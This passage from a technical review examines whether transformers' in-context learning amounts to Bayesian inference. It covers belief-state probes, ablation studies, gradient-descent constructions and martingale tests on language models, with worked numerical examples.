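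The 2026 paper *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* trained transformers on both kinds of decision. The networks approximated the right statistic up to an order-preserving (monotonic) transformation. The researchers also tried to read the decision from intermediate layers. For shifted means, the pattern resembled a sum of many votes, while for variances the decision seemed to require a deeper sequence of steps. This is evidence against the networks using a single fixed similarity average for both tasks.

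But a monotonic transformation preserves decisions but not probabilities. For example, halving every log-likelihood ratio changes the odds without changing which hypothesis is favored. The result is therefore better evidence for a sufficient statistic than for a posterior.

### Belief states inside trained networks

A *probe* is a simple model that researchers fit to a network's internal vectors to find out what information they contain. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used probes to look for posterior probabilities. They trained a transformer on a hidden Markov model called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. An ideal observer of the tokens holds a *belief state*, the posterior distribution over the current hidden state. If $\eta$ is the belief as a row of probabilities, and $T^{(x)}$ holds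 the probabilities of moving between each pair of states while emitting token $x$, Bayes' rule updates the belief to

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1}$$

The denominator makes the new probabilities sum to one. Three probabilities that sum to one can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and for Mess3 the possible beliefs form a fractal there. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear regression from the network's 64-dimensional final vectors to the exact beliefs, and the regression's outputs reproduced the fractal.

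A flexible enough regression might produce such a picture by chance, so they ran several controls. The regression worked about as well on the 80% of the data they held out. Its predictions collapsed to the middle of the triangle when they randomly reassigned beliefs to inputs, and its error fell during training.

In Mess3, the next-token forecast already reflects the differences between beliefs, so another test used a source in which it doesn't. The source repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1, and 0 otherwise. An observer who knows that a new triple is starting and one who has no idea where the triples start both give the next bit a one-half probability of being 1, but their different beliefs lead to different forecasts for later bits.

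Distances between the beliefs read from the network tracked distances between the exact beliefs ($R^2=0.95$) much better than they tracked distances between next-token forecasts ($R^2=0.31$). The transformer therefore kept information that its next forecast didn't need. The regression recovered the full set of beliefs only when it used the vectors of all layers together.

These beliefs are about the current state of a single fixed hidden Markov model, whereas in-context learning requires inference about a task that changes with each prompt. Shai and colleagues expect similar results for changing tasks but didn't test this. They also say they didn't directly test whether the network uses the beliefs for Bayesian updating.

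Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, examined how a one-layer transformer computes beliefs for Mess3. Bayes' rule updates them one token at a time, but attention processes all earlier tokens in parallel. They propose that attention starts from the belief an observer would hold without seeing any tokens, and adds a separate correction for each token:

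$$\Pr(S_d)+\sum_{s=1}^{d}\big[\Pr(S_d\mid z_s)-\Pr(S_d)\big]$$

Adding a separate correction for each token can give a different result from Bayes' rule. One head raises the probability that the factory's coin is the 0.8 one from 0.5 to 0.8. Adding the same correction for a second head would give 1.1, while the correct posterior is 16/17, or about 0.94. The feed-forward network must therefore transform the sum nonlinearly to get the correct posterior. Probes found the predicted shape for the summed beliefs before the network and for the corrected beliefs after it.

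The theory also predicts the attention weights. A token's influence on the belief should be multiplied by $1-3x$ for each further step back, where $x$ is the probability of moving to each of the other states. With $x=0.15$, the multiplier is 0.55, so a token three steps further back should have about 17% of the influence. The measured weights followed this pattern closely and hardly depended on which tokens were present. The attention weights in this network therefore reflect how quickly evidence goes out of date, rather than posterior probabilities.

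When $x$ exceeds 1/3, the factor is negative and the influence should alternate in sign. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single attention head (one set of queries, keys and values) shouldn't be able to produce this pattern. Networks with one head performed worse in these cases, while networks with two learned the predicted solution, with the heads making opposing contributions. This is stronger evidence than a successful probe because the theory predicted the effect of changing the architecture. But the evidence covers only small networks and one simple family of sources, and the predicted intermediate shapes fitted less well when tokens were very informative about the hidden state.

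### Testing whether the network uses the information

A probe can detect information that does not affect the network's output. To test whether the information has an effect, researchers can remove a component of the network or a direction in its internal vectors and measure how the predictions change.

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) took transformers that predict almost exactly like Bayesian predictors and removed parts of them. In one task, each sequence randomly pairs 20 inputs with 20 outputs, without repeating an output. Each revealed pair rules out one output, so the correct forecast for a new input gives equal probability to every unused output. The network's uncertainty (the entropy of its forecast) differed from the exact value by 0.003 bits on average.

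Removing any single layer increased this error more than tenfold, and removing one attention head in the first layer did more damage than removing any other head. The network therefore needs these parts, but the removals don't show what they compute. The network doesn't need a posterior over the roughly $2.4\times10^{18}$ possible pairings, because a list of the outputs already used is a sufficient statistic.

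In another task, the network received the probabilities of a new hidden Markov model at the start of each sequence and had to track its state. Agarwal and colleagues compared the full network with one trained without attention in its top two layers. Both networks were trained on 20 predictions per sequence. The table gives the average entropy error in bits.

| Predictions per sequence | Full network | No attention in the top two layers |
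|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.000075 | 0.0016 |
| 30 | 0.0125 | 0.555 |
| 50 | 0.0288 | 1.79 |

Late attention was therefore almost unnecessary at the training length but essential on longer sequences. The full network's tiny error also depends on its settings, since another transformer of about the same size had an error of 0.049 bits in the paper's comparison of architectures.

They further argue that attention mostly routes information while the feed-forward layers do most of the numerical updating. Their evidence is how well a linear probe predicts the exact entropy before and after each part of a layer. The plot's caption contradicts itself on whether a positive change means a better or a worse probe, so this claim needs confirmation. They report that a companion paper, *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025), finds that attention patterns settle early in training while the values continue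 to improve.

Pretrained language models are a harder test. In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025), Agarwal, Dalal and Misra gave them prompts with 0 to 8 labelled words, such as "happy is positive", followed by a query word. They calculated the exact uncertainty for a simple model of these labels and compared it with the position of each network's last-layer activations along their main direction of variation. The two correlated at about 0.65 to 0.80 in four models, including Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, but at only 0.03 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which compresses its keys and values. When they shuffled the labels, adding examples barely changed the position, so it didn't merely reflect prompt length.

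They then removed this direction from Pythia-410M, a small open model, as it processed the prompts. If $v$ is a value vector and $u$ is a vector of length 1 along the direction, the edited vector is

$$\tilde v=v-(v\cdot u)\,u$$

Removing the uncertainty direction disrupted the model's internal ordering by uncertainty, while removing random directions in the same way left it intact. But the model's predictions didn't become correspondingly less Bayesian. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the direction is a readout of uncertainty rather than a bottleneck for the computation. The network may store the same information in several places, or later steps may make little use of this direction.

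A more specific test would change the network's internal odds and check whether the forecast changes as Bayes' rule requires. In a network trained on the factory's coins, changing the odds from 256:1 to 1:1 should lower the forecast from 0.798 to 0.5. If the forecast followed Bayes' rule across the whole range of odds, the network would be using the posterior, not just containing information from which a probe can recover it.

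## Gradient descent and Bayesian inference as descriptions of the same predictor

In one rival account of in-context learning, which does not involve posteriors, the forward pass uses the demonstrations as a small training set and fits a model to them by *gradient descent*. This method repeatedly changes a model's weights by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The weights that change belong to a temporary model held in the network's internal vectors, so the network's own weights stay fixed. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022) that a single attention layer can perform one such step.

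### One attention layer as one gradient step

Suppose the temporary model is linear and predicts $w\cdot x$ for an input $x$. Its loss on $N$ demonstrations is the average squared error, divided by two for convenience:

$$L(w)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^N(y_i-w\cdot x_i)^2$$

A gradient step of size $\eta$ from $w=0$ gives $w=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,x_i$. The prediction for a new input $x$ is then

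$$w\cdot x=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N(x_i\cdot x)\,y_i$$

This is a weighted sum of the demonstrated outputs. An attention layer computes it if the keys are the demonstrated inputs, the query is the new input and the values are the demonstrated outputs. The layer must use *linear attention*, which has no softmax, so its weights can be negative and need not sum to one.

For ten pairs with $x=1$ and $y=3$, a gradient step of size 0.5 gives an estimate of 1.5. The construction also subtracts the new prediction from each stored output, leaving a remainder of 1.5. A second layer takes another step on this remainder, which raises the estimate by 0.75 to 2.25.

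To test whether training produces this design, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear-attention layer on noiseless regression tasks with ten inputs and ten demonstrations. Its loss equalled that of one gradient step with the best step size. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights closely matched the constructed ones, and averaging the two sets of weights left the loss unchanged. Both predictors also got worse in the same way when inputs were larger than those in training. Because the weights matched, this is stronger evidence than agreement between outputs alone.

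The evidence for deeper networks is weaker. They did better than plain gradient descent, and their predictions matched a variant that also transforms the inputs before each step, so that one step size suits all directions better. Getting this match for five layers required tuning ten settings, and averaging the weights now raised the loss. The match was also worse with softmax attention. Ordinary prompts put inputs and outputs at separate positions, so a network has to use some of its layers to pair them, and two-layer networks trained on such prompts matched one gradient step rather than two.

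### Three routes to an estimate

Gradient descent can also lead to the Bayesian answer. Take the same ten pairs, with a noise variance and a prior variance of 1. The ridge loss is half the squared errors plus half the squared weight:

$$\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{10}(y_i-wx_i)^2+\frac12w^2$$

Its lowest point is the posterior mean derived earlier, $30/11\approx2.73$. Its slope at $w$ is $11w-30$, so a gradient-descent step of size 0.05 changes $w$ to $w+0.05(30-11w)=1.5+0.45w$. Starting from zero, gradient descent produces the estimates 1.5, 2.175 and 2.479 in its first three steps and converges to $30/11$, so it is one way to compute the Bayesian posterior mean.

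The table compares this route with one that drops the penalty on the weight and one that applies Bayes' rule to one pair at a time. In the latter, the $n$-th pair changes the estimate from $w$ to $w+(3-w)/(n+1)$.

| Procedure | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 5 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on the ridge loss, all ten pairs | 1.500 | 2.175 | 2.479 | 2.677 | 2.726 |
| Gradient descent on squared errors alone, all ten pairs | 1.500 | 2.250 | 2.625 | 2.906 | 2.997 |
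| Bayes' rule, one new pair per step | 1.500 | 2.000 | 2.250 | 2.500 | 2.727 |

Each Bayesian update moves the estimate by a fraction of the latest error, so it looks like a gradient step whose size shrinks as evidence accumulates. If a network worked this way, "gradient descent" and "Bayesian updating" would describe the same arithmetic.

Without the penalty, gradient descent converges to 3, but stopping early has a similar effect to a prior that favours small weights. Three steps give 2.625, which is also the ridge estimate with a penalty of about 1.43. With several inputs, the two methods no longer match. In a direction where the squared inputs sum to 1 instead of 10, three steps recover 14% of the least-squares weight, and ridge regression with the same penalty recovers 41%. An experimenter could use such prompts to tell the methods apart.

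### How depth and noise change the best match

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek et al. (2022) proved that transformers can carry out gradient descent steps or exactly update a ridge regression solution with one new example. They then trained transformers on regression tasks with eight inputs to see which algorithm best matched the transformers' predictions.

With noisy outputs, a large transformer matched ridge regression. For every noise variance $\sigma^2$ and prior variance $\tau^2$ tested, the best-matching penalty was the Bayes-optimal one, $\sigma^2/\tau^2$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as learning how much to trust the examples. The Bayesian account predicts the penalty before training, whereas gradient descent on the squared errors alone can account for it only if something adjusts the number or size of the steps to the noise.

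The researchers varied the depth using noiseless data and looked at prompts with fewer demonstrations than inputs.

| Layers | Closest standard algorithm |
|---|---|
| 1 | One gradient step, though the match was poor in absolute terms |
| 2 to 4 | Ridge regression |
| 8 or more | Least squares, which is Bayes-optimal here |

The networks with two to four layers thus behaved as though the data were noisy, possibly because they had too few layers to finish an iterative calculation. Stopping such a calculation early shrinks estimates much as a ridge penalty does. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

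A single linear layer can fail to match the posterior mean even if training finds its best weights. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that the best such layer implements one gradient step. If weights, inputs and noise all come from a standard normal distribution, and every prompt has ten pairs with a single input, the best fixed multiplier for $\sum x_iy_i$ is 1/13, which gives 2.31 for our ten pairs. The posterior mean instead divides $\sum x_iy_i$ by $\sum x_i^2+1$, which is 11 for this prompt. In nine prompts out of ten, $\sum x_i^2$ is between about 4 and 18, so no fixed multiplier is right for all of them. Gradient descent therefore describes this layer's output better than the posterior mean does, but the multiplier still depends on the prior and the noise.

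Akyürek and colleagues also used probes to look for intermediate results in a trained 16-layer network. The sum $\sum x_iy_i$ became readable around layer 7 and the least-squares weights around layer 12. Gradient descent and the exact formula both start from that sum, so this order doesn't favour either account. In another test, networks with eight inputs came close to ridge regression with internal vectors of only 16 numbers, although the exact construction needs on the order of $8^2=64$. The trained networks may therefore use a method that needs smaller vectors.

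Some researchers have proposed ways to combine the accounts. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) describes a hypothesis from earlier work that small transformers approximate Bayesian inference by gradient descent, and that larger ones come closer because they can take more steps. The hypothesis fits the results on depth, but it requires a loss that the Bayesian answer minimizes. In *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, Fan (2026) treats the posterior predictive as the target of both in-context learning and fine-tuning, and calls the gradient-descent reading complementary. This connects the accounts through a shared target but doesn't derive one from the other.

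### Choosing among algorithms

No single ridge penalty is optimal for every prompt if the noise level differs between prompts. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, trained one transformer on linear tasks with a noise level of either 0.1 or 0.5, without labelling the noise level. After 20 examples, the transformer came close to the Bayes-optimal error at both noise levels and did better than ridge regression with any fixed penalty. Transformers trained on only one noise level did well on that level and less well on the other.

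They call this *in-context algorithm selection* and construct two ways in which a transformer could do it:

- It could calculate a summary of the prompt and use it to pick a method. For example, it could use regression if the outputs are continuous and classification if they are only 0 and 1.
- It could fit several ridge estimates to some of the demonstrations, test them on the rest and use the one with the lowest error.

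The underlying algorithms use gradient descent. A transformer with $L+1$ layers can approximate $L$ gradient steps on many smooth losses, with an error that grows only linearly with $L$. The construction replaces softmax with a simpler function.

A Bayesian predictor would average over the noise levels instead of choosing one. The difference is negligible in long prompts, where one level has nearly all the posterior probability, but it can be noticeable in short ones. Suppose the prior variance of the weight is 1 and the only demonstration has $x=1$ and $y=1$. The ridge estimates for the two noise levels are 0.99 and 0.80. The output is about equally likely under both levels, so the Bayesian estimate is about 0.90. A predictor that selects one level must output 0.99 or 0.80. It also can't use the second method to select the level, because a single demonstration can't be used for both fitting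 and testing.

The closest evidence favours averaging. Panwar and colleagues trained a transformer on two groups of linear functions, and it averaged over the groups instead of picking one. Wakayama and Suzuki also report that a transformer reproduced the behaviour of a Bayesian mixture and nearly matched an oracle predictor after three or four examples. So although the constructions of Bai and colleagues prove that transformers can select algorithms, trained transformers may get similar results in another way.

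### Prompts on which the accounts disagree

Two descriptions that give the same output for every prompt may describe the same predictor at different levels. An experiment can show that at least one is wrong if their outputs differ on some prompts.

One such difference arises when the prior isn't normal. For the earlier list of two weights, +1 and −1, with a noise variance of 1, the posterior mean is $\tanh(\sum x_iy_i)$. After one pair with $x=1$, it is 0.76 if $y=1$ and 0.96 if $y=2$. With gradient descent on squared errors, starting from zero, the estimate doubles when all the outputs double, regardless of the number of steps and with or without the ridge penalty.

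Raventós and colleagues found that transformers trained on short lists of tasks come close to the memorizing predictor, so these transformers must depart from this kind of gradient descent. Gradient descent on the negative log posterior would not always give the Bayesian prediction either, because it moves toward a peak and the posterior mean may lie between two peaks, as it did in the mixture of Panwar and colleagues.

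Supporters of the gradient-descent account can reply that the network uses a different loss or transforms the inputs first. Von Oswald and colleagues prove that feed-forward layers can supply such transformations, and their networks learned sine waves in a similar way. But if we can choose the loss and the transformation after seeing the outputs, the account rules out as little as a Bayesian account with a freely chosen prior.

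Gradient descent and Bayesian inference also differ when noise is correlated. Suppose a prompt has three pairs with $x=1$ and outputs 3, 3 and 1, and the first two outputs always share the same error. A Bayesian who knows this counts them as one observation and estimates $(3+1)/3\approx1.33$. Gradient descent on the usual ridge loss counts them as two and converges to $7/4=1.75$. It would reach 1.33 if the loss gave the first two pairs half weight, but choosing those weights requires the same knowledge about the noise that the Bayesian used.

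The accounts also differ about uncertainty. After ten pairs with $x=1$ and $y=3$, the posterior variance of the weight is 1/11, so the forecast for an input of 10 has a variance of $1+100/11\approx10.1$. A single pair with $x=1$ and $y=5.45$ gives the same estimate of the weight, 2.73, but the variance of the forecast is 51. Gradient descent on the ridge loss returns only the estimate, so its result is the same for both prompts. In their regression experiments, von Oswald and colleagues and Akyürek and colleagues trained networks on squared error, for which only the mean has to be accurate. A network trained on log loss has to get the variance right as well, though it could still do so iteratively, as in the construction by Kang and colleagues.

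### A separation result for hidden-state tasks

Zhang and Xing (2026), in *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces*, claim to prove that Bayesian prediction can beat the gradient-descent approach by an arbitrarily large factor. In their tasks, a hidden state $z_t$ changes over time, and the predictor sees only a noisy version of it:

$$z_t=Az_{t-1}+w_t,\qquad x_t=Cz_t+v_t$$

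The matrices $A$ and $C$ and the sizes of the normally distributed disturbances $w_t$ and $v_t$ vary between tasks. If they are known, the *Kalman filter* gives the exact posterior mean of the state by correcting a running estimate after each observation.

Zhang and Xing apply this to selective state-space networks such as Mamba. These networks keep a running vector instead of using attention. How they update the vector depends on each new input, so with suitable weights they can carry out the Kalman filter.

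Their first theorem is that, after training on enough tasks, such a network's predictions converge to the Bayes-optimal ones as the sequence gets longer. It assumes that the network is expressive enough, that training finds the best possible weights and that the prior covers all the parameters. It also requires that the observations reveal the hidden state and that the disturbances reach every part of it. The theorem doesn't favour one architecture, because the log-loss identity has a counterpart for squared error, which implies that a transformer with enough expressive power and perfect training would reach the same predictor.

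The separation theorem covers noise that persists over time, $v_t=\alpha v_{t-1}+\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,\epsilon_t$. Zhang and Xing compare the Bayesian predictor with methods that fit the context by least squares as though the noise were independent. They conclude that ignoring the correlation multiplies the excess error by a factor of order $1/(1-\alpha^2)$, which is about 10 for $\alpha=0.95$ and 50 for $\alpha=0.99$.

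The result depends heavily on the predictor chosen for comparison. Zhang and Xing represent a transformer that runs gradient descent by the value of $y$ that minimizes $\sum_i(y-x_i)^2+\lambda y^2$, which is a slightly shrunken average of all past observations, regardless of their order. In their example, the state follows $z_t=0.9z_{t-1}+w_t$, where $w_t$ has variance 1. A long average of such a series tends to zero, so with $\alpha=0.95$ this predictor's mean squared error approaches 6.26, the variance of the series. A least-squares fit of each observation to the one before it would reach about 1.10, and no predictor can get below 1.0975.

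This simple regression is also much closer to von Oswald and colleagues' proposal that a transformer pairs neighbouring items in a sequence as inputs and outputs. The theorem thus shows that averaging is a bad way to track a moving state, but the evidence suggests that transformers are not limited to averaging. For example, the transformers that Shai and colleagues studied encoded accurate probabilities for a changing hidden state.

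In one experiment, the state-space network came close to the Bayes-optimal error, while a transformer of about the same size levelled off at a higher error. But that transformer had a single layer of linear attention and no positional encoding, so it was poorly suited to using the order of the observations. In a second experiment, on artificial text with 50 hidden topics, a small Mamba model beat a transformer that had softmax attention and positional information but only one attention layer. Zhang and Xing also describe an experiment with correlated noise, the setting of the separation theorem, but report no results from it.

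### From regression to language models

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) distinguishes two hypotheses. The first is that, for a given task, some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. The second is that this equivalence holds for any weights produced by ordinary pretraining and for any well-defined task. The constructions support only the first. The regression networks also trained on prompts like those they were tested on, whereas language models train on ordinary text.

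Shen and colleagues raise several objections to the stronger hypothesis:

- **Number of examples.** The construction multiplies by $\eta/N$, so its weights depend on the number of demonstrations, and they become infinite when there are none.
- **Sparsity.** In a model as wide as LLaMA-7B, over 99.99% of the entries in the constructed key and query matrices would be zero. The real matrices are much less sparse.
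- **Training.** The language model GPT-J's in-context accuracy on a news-classification task stayed about the same over a stretch of pretraining while its weights kept changing. A construction with one particular set of weights can't explain this.
- **Order.** A gradient step on a whole batch of examples doesn't depend on their order, but the predictions of language models do.

The sparsity objection is weakened by the fact that sparsity depends on the choice of coordinates. In two dimensions, the matrix that keeps the first coordinate and sets the second to zero has three zeros among its four entries. After the coordinates are rotated by 45 degrees, the matrix for the same operation can have 0.5 in every entry. A network could therefore carry out the construction with dense matrices. Similarly, changing weights don't rule out a stable algorithm, because many sets of weights can carry out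 the same algorithm.

The objection about order is stronger, but it applies equally to a Bayesian predictor that treats the demonstrations as independent given the task. Gradient descent depends on order if it processes one example at a time. For example, with $x=1$, a step size of 0.5 and outputs of 3 and then 1, the estimate goes from 0 to 1.5 and then to 1.25. In the reverse order, it ends at 1.75. Shen and colleagues therefore also measured variants of gradient descent. They used ten orders of eight demonstrations on LLaMA-7B and report that in-context learning and gradient descent differ in their sensitivity to order.

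They also compared prompting with actual fine-tuning on the same demonstrations. The two changed the model's output distribution in different ways, and the size of the difference varied with the dataset, the model and the number of demonstrations. This counts against the claim by Dai and colleagues (2023) that in-context learning is implicit fine-tuning.

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023), by Deutch and colleagues, questions the evidence for that claim. Untrained models, which can't learn in context, got similarity scores comparable to those of trained ones, so a high score alone is weak evidence. Deutch and colleagues also point out that in fine-tuning, the change to an early layer depends on calculations in later layers, whereas in a forward pass, early layers finish before later ones begin. A version of gradient descent that followed this order matched in-context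 learning better.

These comparisons concern gradient descent on the language model's own weights. Von Oswald and colleagues instead proposed gradient descent on a small temporary model inside the forward pass, which fine-tuning experiments can't rule out. To test this proposal on a language model, researchers would have to specify the temporary model, its loss and its starting point before looking at the outputs.

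## Exchangeability and the martingale property

The Bayesian account of language models is hard to test because a language model's prior is unknown. But some consequences of Bayesian prediction hold for every prior, and researchers can test for those by sampling from a model.

### Two properties that hold for every prior

A predictor treats a sequence of observations as *exchangeable* if reordering them leaves the probability of the sequence unchanged:

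$$p(z_1,\dots,z_n)=p(z_{\sigma(1)},\dots,z_{\sigma(n)})\quad\text{for every length } n \text{ and every reordering }\sigma$$

Laplace's rule gives heads-heads-tails a probability of $\frac12\times\frac23\times\frac14=\frac1{12}$ and heads-tails-heads a probability of $\frac12\times\frac13\times\frac24=\frac1{12}$. The tosses aren't independent under this rule, because each head raises the probability of heads on the next toss, but reordering them doesn't change the probability of the sequence.

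The same holds for any Bayesian model of independent draws from one unknown source. Given the source $\theta$, the probability of a sequence is a product, and the order of the factors doesn't affect a product. Averaging over a prior $\pi$ preserves this:

$$p(z_1,\dots,z_n)=\int\prod_{i=1}^n p(z_i\mid\theta)\;\pi(\theta)\,d\theta$$

*De Finetti's theorem* is the converse. If a predictor assigns exchangeable probabilities to every finite stretch of an infinite sequence, and the observations take values in a well-behaved space, such as any finite vocabulary, then all its probabilities can be written in the form above for some prior over sources. The predictor therefore forecasts as though it had that prior, even if it doesn't represent one internally.

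De Finetti's theorem requires an infinite sequence. Suppose we draw both balls from an urn with one red and one black ball. Red-black and black-red each have probability one half, so the two draws are exchangeable. But they are not a mixture of independent, identically distributed draws, because under any such mixture the two colours would match with probability at least one half, and here they never match.

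The *martingale property* concerns forecasts at different distances into the future. Given the data so far, the next observation and any later one must have the same forecast:

$$p(z_{n+1}=z\mid z_1,\dots,z_n)=p(z_{n+k}=z\mid z_1,\dots,z_n)\quad\text{for every } k\ge1$$

A Bayesian model of independent draws satisfies this because, for each possible source, all future draws have the same distribution. It follows that predictions don't change on average when a model generates the next observation itself and conditions on it. After 7 heads in ten tosses, Laplace's rule forecasts heads with probability 8/12. An imagined head would raise the forecast to 9/13, and an imagined tail would lower it to 8/13. Weighting these by their own probabilities gives

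$$\frac{8}{12}\times\frac{9}{13}+\frac{4}{12}\times\frac{8}{13}=\frac{104}{156}=\frac{8}{12}$$

A network that forecasts with only the more probable of the factory's two biases fails this check. After one head, it forecasts 0.8. A second head would leave the forecast at 0.8, but a tail would make the two biases equally probable and lower it to 0.5, so the average of the next forecast is $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.5=0.74$ rather than 0.8.

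Exchangeability implies the martingale property, but the converse is false. For example, a forecaster might give heads a probability of 0.5 on the first toss, move to 0.6 if it lands heads or 0.4 if it lands tails, and never move again. The expected next forecast always equals the current one, yet heads-heads-tails has a probability of 0.12 and tails-heads-heads has a probability of 0.08. Passing a martingale test is therefore weaker evidence for Bayesian prediction than failing one is evidence against it.

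### Tests on six language models

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) motivates the test with a drug trial. A company has results for 50 of its 100 patients and uses a language model to generate the other 50. The generated results add no information, so on average they shouldn't change the forecast. If they do, the model has in effect created evidence from its own output.

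The experiments used three kinds of data:

- **Coin tosses** with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7.
- **Gaussian numbers** from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of −1, 0 or 1.
- **Clinical records** in text. Half the patients had a fever, and the disease affected 70% of those with a fever and 30% of those without.

For the coins and numbers, each prompt contained 20, 50 or 100 observations and a statement that they were independent draws from one distribution. Each model then continued the list, typically 200 times per setting. Falck and colleagues calculated three diagnostics from these continuations.

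1. **Drift.** They compared the average value in the first half of the paths with the average in the second half. For Gaussian data they also compared the averages of the squared values.
2. **Association between draws.** Under Laplace's rule after 7 heads in ten, any two future tosses are both heads with probability 0.462, whether they are neighbours or far apart. The second diagnostic checks whether a generated value is as strongly associated with a later value as with the next one.
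3. **Shrinking uncertainty.** Each path yields an estimate of the source, such as its share of heads. The spread of these estimates across paths reflects how unsure the model is about the source. If the paths lengthen in step with the data, the spread should halve when the data quadruple.

To measure how much each statistic varies by chance, they sampled paths from a Bayesian predictor with a broad prior. A model failed one of the first two checks if its statistic fell outside the resulting 95% interval. They tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, on some of the data, GPT-4.

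| Data | Generated path | Result on the first two diagnostics |
|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | Half as long as the data | Most models passed; GPT-4 failed at biases 0.3 and 0.5, and the smaller GPT-3 did badly |
| Coin tosses | Twice as long | Failures became more frequent |
| Coin tosses | Ten times as long (Llama and Mistral only) | Larger failures, with a steady drift towards heads |
| Gaussian, mean −1 | Half as long | Every model tested failed except GPT-3.5 |
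| Gaussian, mean 0 | Half as long | Models often passed |
| Clinical records | Half as long | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models reported, both deviated |

GPT-3.5 succeeded on Gaussian data, but its generated values had a variance of 0.71, which is too low for a Bayesian forecast. A Bayesian forecast must have a variance above 1 because it includes both noise of variance 1 and uncertainty about the mean. On the third diagnostic, uncertainty shrank more slowly than the Bayesian rate in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, while Mistral-7B and the larger GPT-3 came closer to that rate.

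The failures on long paths are weaker evidence than those on short ones. If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each generated value, it makes at least one error in 22% of paths of 25 values and 63% of paths of 100. Falck and colleagues made this point, so they concentrated on short paths and discarded outlying ones. The Gaussian failures are harder to explain by such errors, although each number takes several tokens, which gives a model more chances to make one.

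GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generally did worst, and they were the only models with *instruction tuning*, further training to follow requests. This suggests that this tuning makes models less Bayesian, but a comparison of six models that differ in many other ways can't establish it. Fine-tuning the smaller GPT-3 on similar data brought it closer to the martingale property, though it still failed some checks.

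All six models are now old. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on Llama-3.1-8B, a somewhat newer model. They had it answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view. The average answer probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Most of the drift disappeared when the prompt began with five answers the model had given separately to the same question.

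Kim and colleagues point out that steady averages are necessary for the martingale property but not sufficient. Simple copying can also produce them. A model that repeated its past answers in proportion to their frequency would give "A" a probability of 0.7 after seven "A"s in ten answers, and the average probability of "A" after one more answer would still be $0.7\times\frac{8}{11}+0.3\times\frac{7}{11}=0.7$.

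Llama-3.1-8B is also far smaller than the leading models of 2026. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested models from several years, but they examined the models' reported beliefs. These beliefs generally violated Bayes' rule unless the models could reason at length or run code.

### From a failed test to "not Bayesian"

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian. Their argument has four premises:

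1. A Bayesian model of independent draws from one unknown source treats the draws as exchangeable.
2. Exchangeable draws have the martingale property.
3. On prompts that list independent draws, language models violate the martingale property.
4. On such prompts, a Bayesian learner would model the list as independent draws from one source.

The first two are theorems, but the third is a matter of degree, because a network can satisfy the property only approximately unless its design enforces it. An unusual prior is unlikely to explain the larger failures, since the data soon outweigh most priors. In one coin setting, a prior equivalent to having already seen ten tails changed the reference intervals by only about 0.0001. GPT-3.5 was too confident after few tosses, as a strong prior on the coin's bias would make it, but too uncertain after many, so no single prior fits its uncertainty.

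The fourth premise is the weakest. Suppose a forecaster knows that a coin is fair but believes that, before each toss, there is a 10% chance that somebody permanently swaps it for a two-headed one. The forecast for heads is 0.55 on the next toss and 0.595 on the one after. These forecasts violate the martingale property even though the forecaster applies Bayes' rule correctly to a source that changes over time.

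A language model's next-token probabilities always define a joint distribution over texts, so its forecasts can drift without violating the laws of probability. Drift means that the model's distribution for the tenth generated toss differs from its distribution for the first. Even an exact Bayesian predictor's forecasts can depend on the order of the data, as they do for the synthetic documents that Xie and colleagues created.

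In ordinary text, order helps predict what comes next. Topics shift gradually, lists often follow a ranking or a date, and recent words usually predict the next one better than distant words do. A Bayesian predictor whose prior is the pretraining task distribution should therefore allow for such patterns. The coin prompts did state that the tosses were independent, and a reader who trusted that statement would ignore their order. But a model trained to predict documents should treat the statement as evidence of independence only to the extent that similar statements in its training text came before independent data, and some of that text may contain tosses that people made up.

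This defence makes the Bayesian account harder to test, because a prior that can include any dependence on position can fit any drift. The tests still count against the more specific claim that language models treat demonstrations as independent evidence about one fixed task.

### What order effects cost in log loss

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (2025, revised 2026), Chlon, Khamis and colleagues accept that language models aren't exactly exchangeable predictors and ask how much this matters for prediction. By the log-loss identity, an order effect hurts prediction only to the extent that it raises the KL divergence between the Bayesian forecast and the model's.

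Take a set of examples whose order carries no information. Let $b$ be the Bayesian forecast, $q^g$ the model's forecast when it reads the examples in order $g$, and $\bar q$ the average of its forecasts over orders. Then

$$\mathbb E_g\big[\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q^g)\big]=\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,\bar q)+J,\qquad J=\mathbb E_{y\sim b}\big[\log\bar q(y)-\mathbb E_g\log q^g(y)\big]\ge0$$

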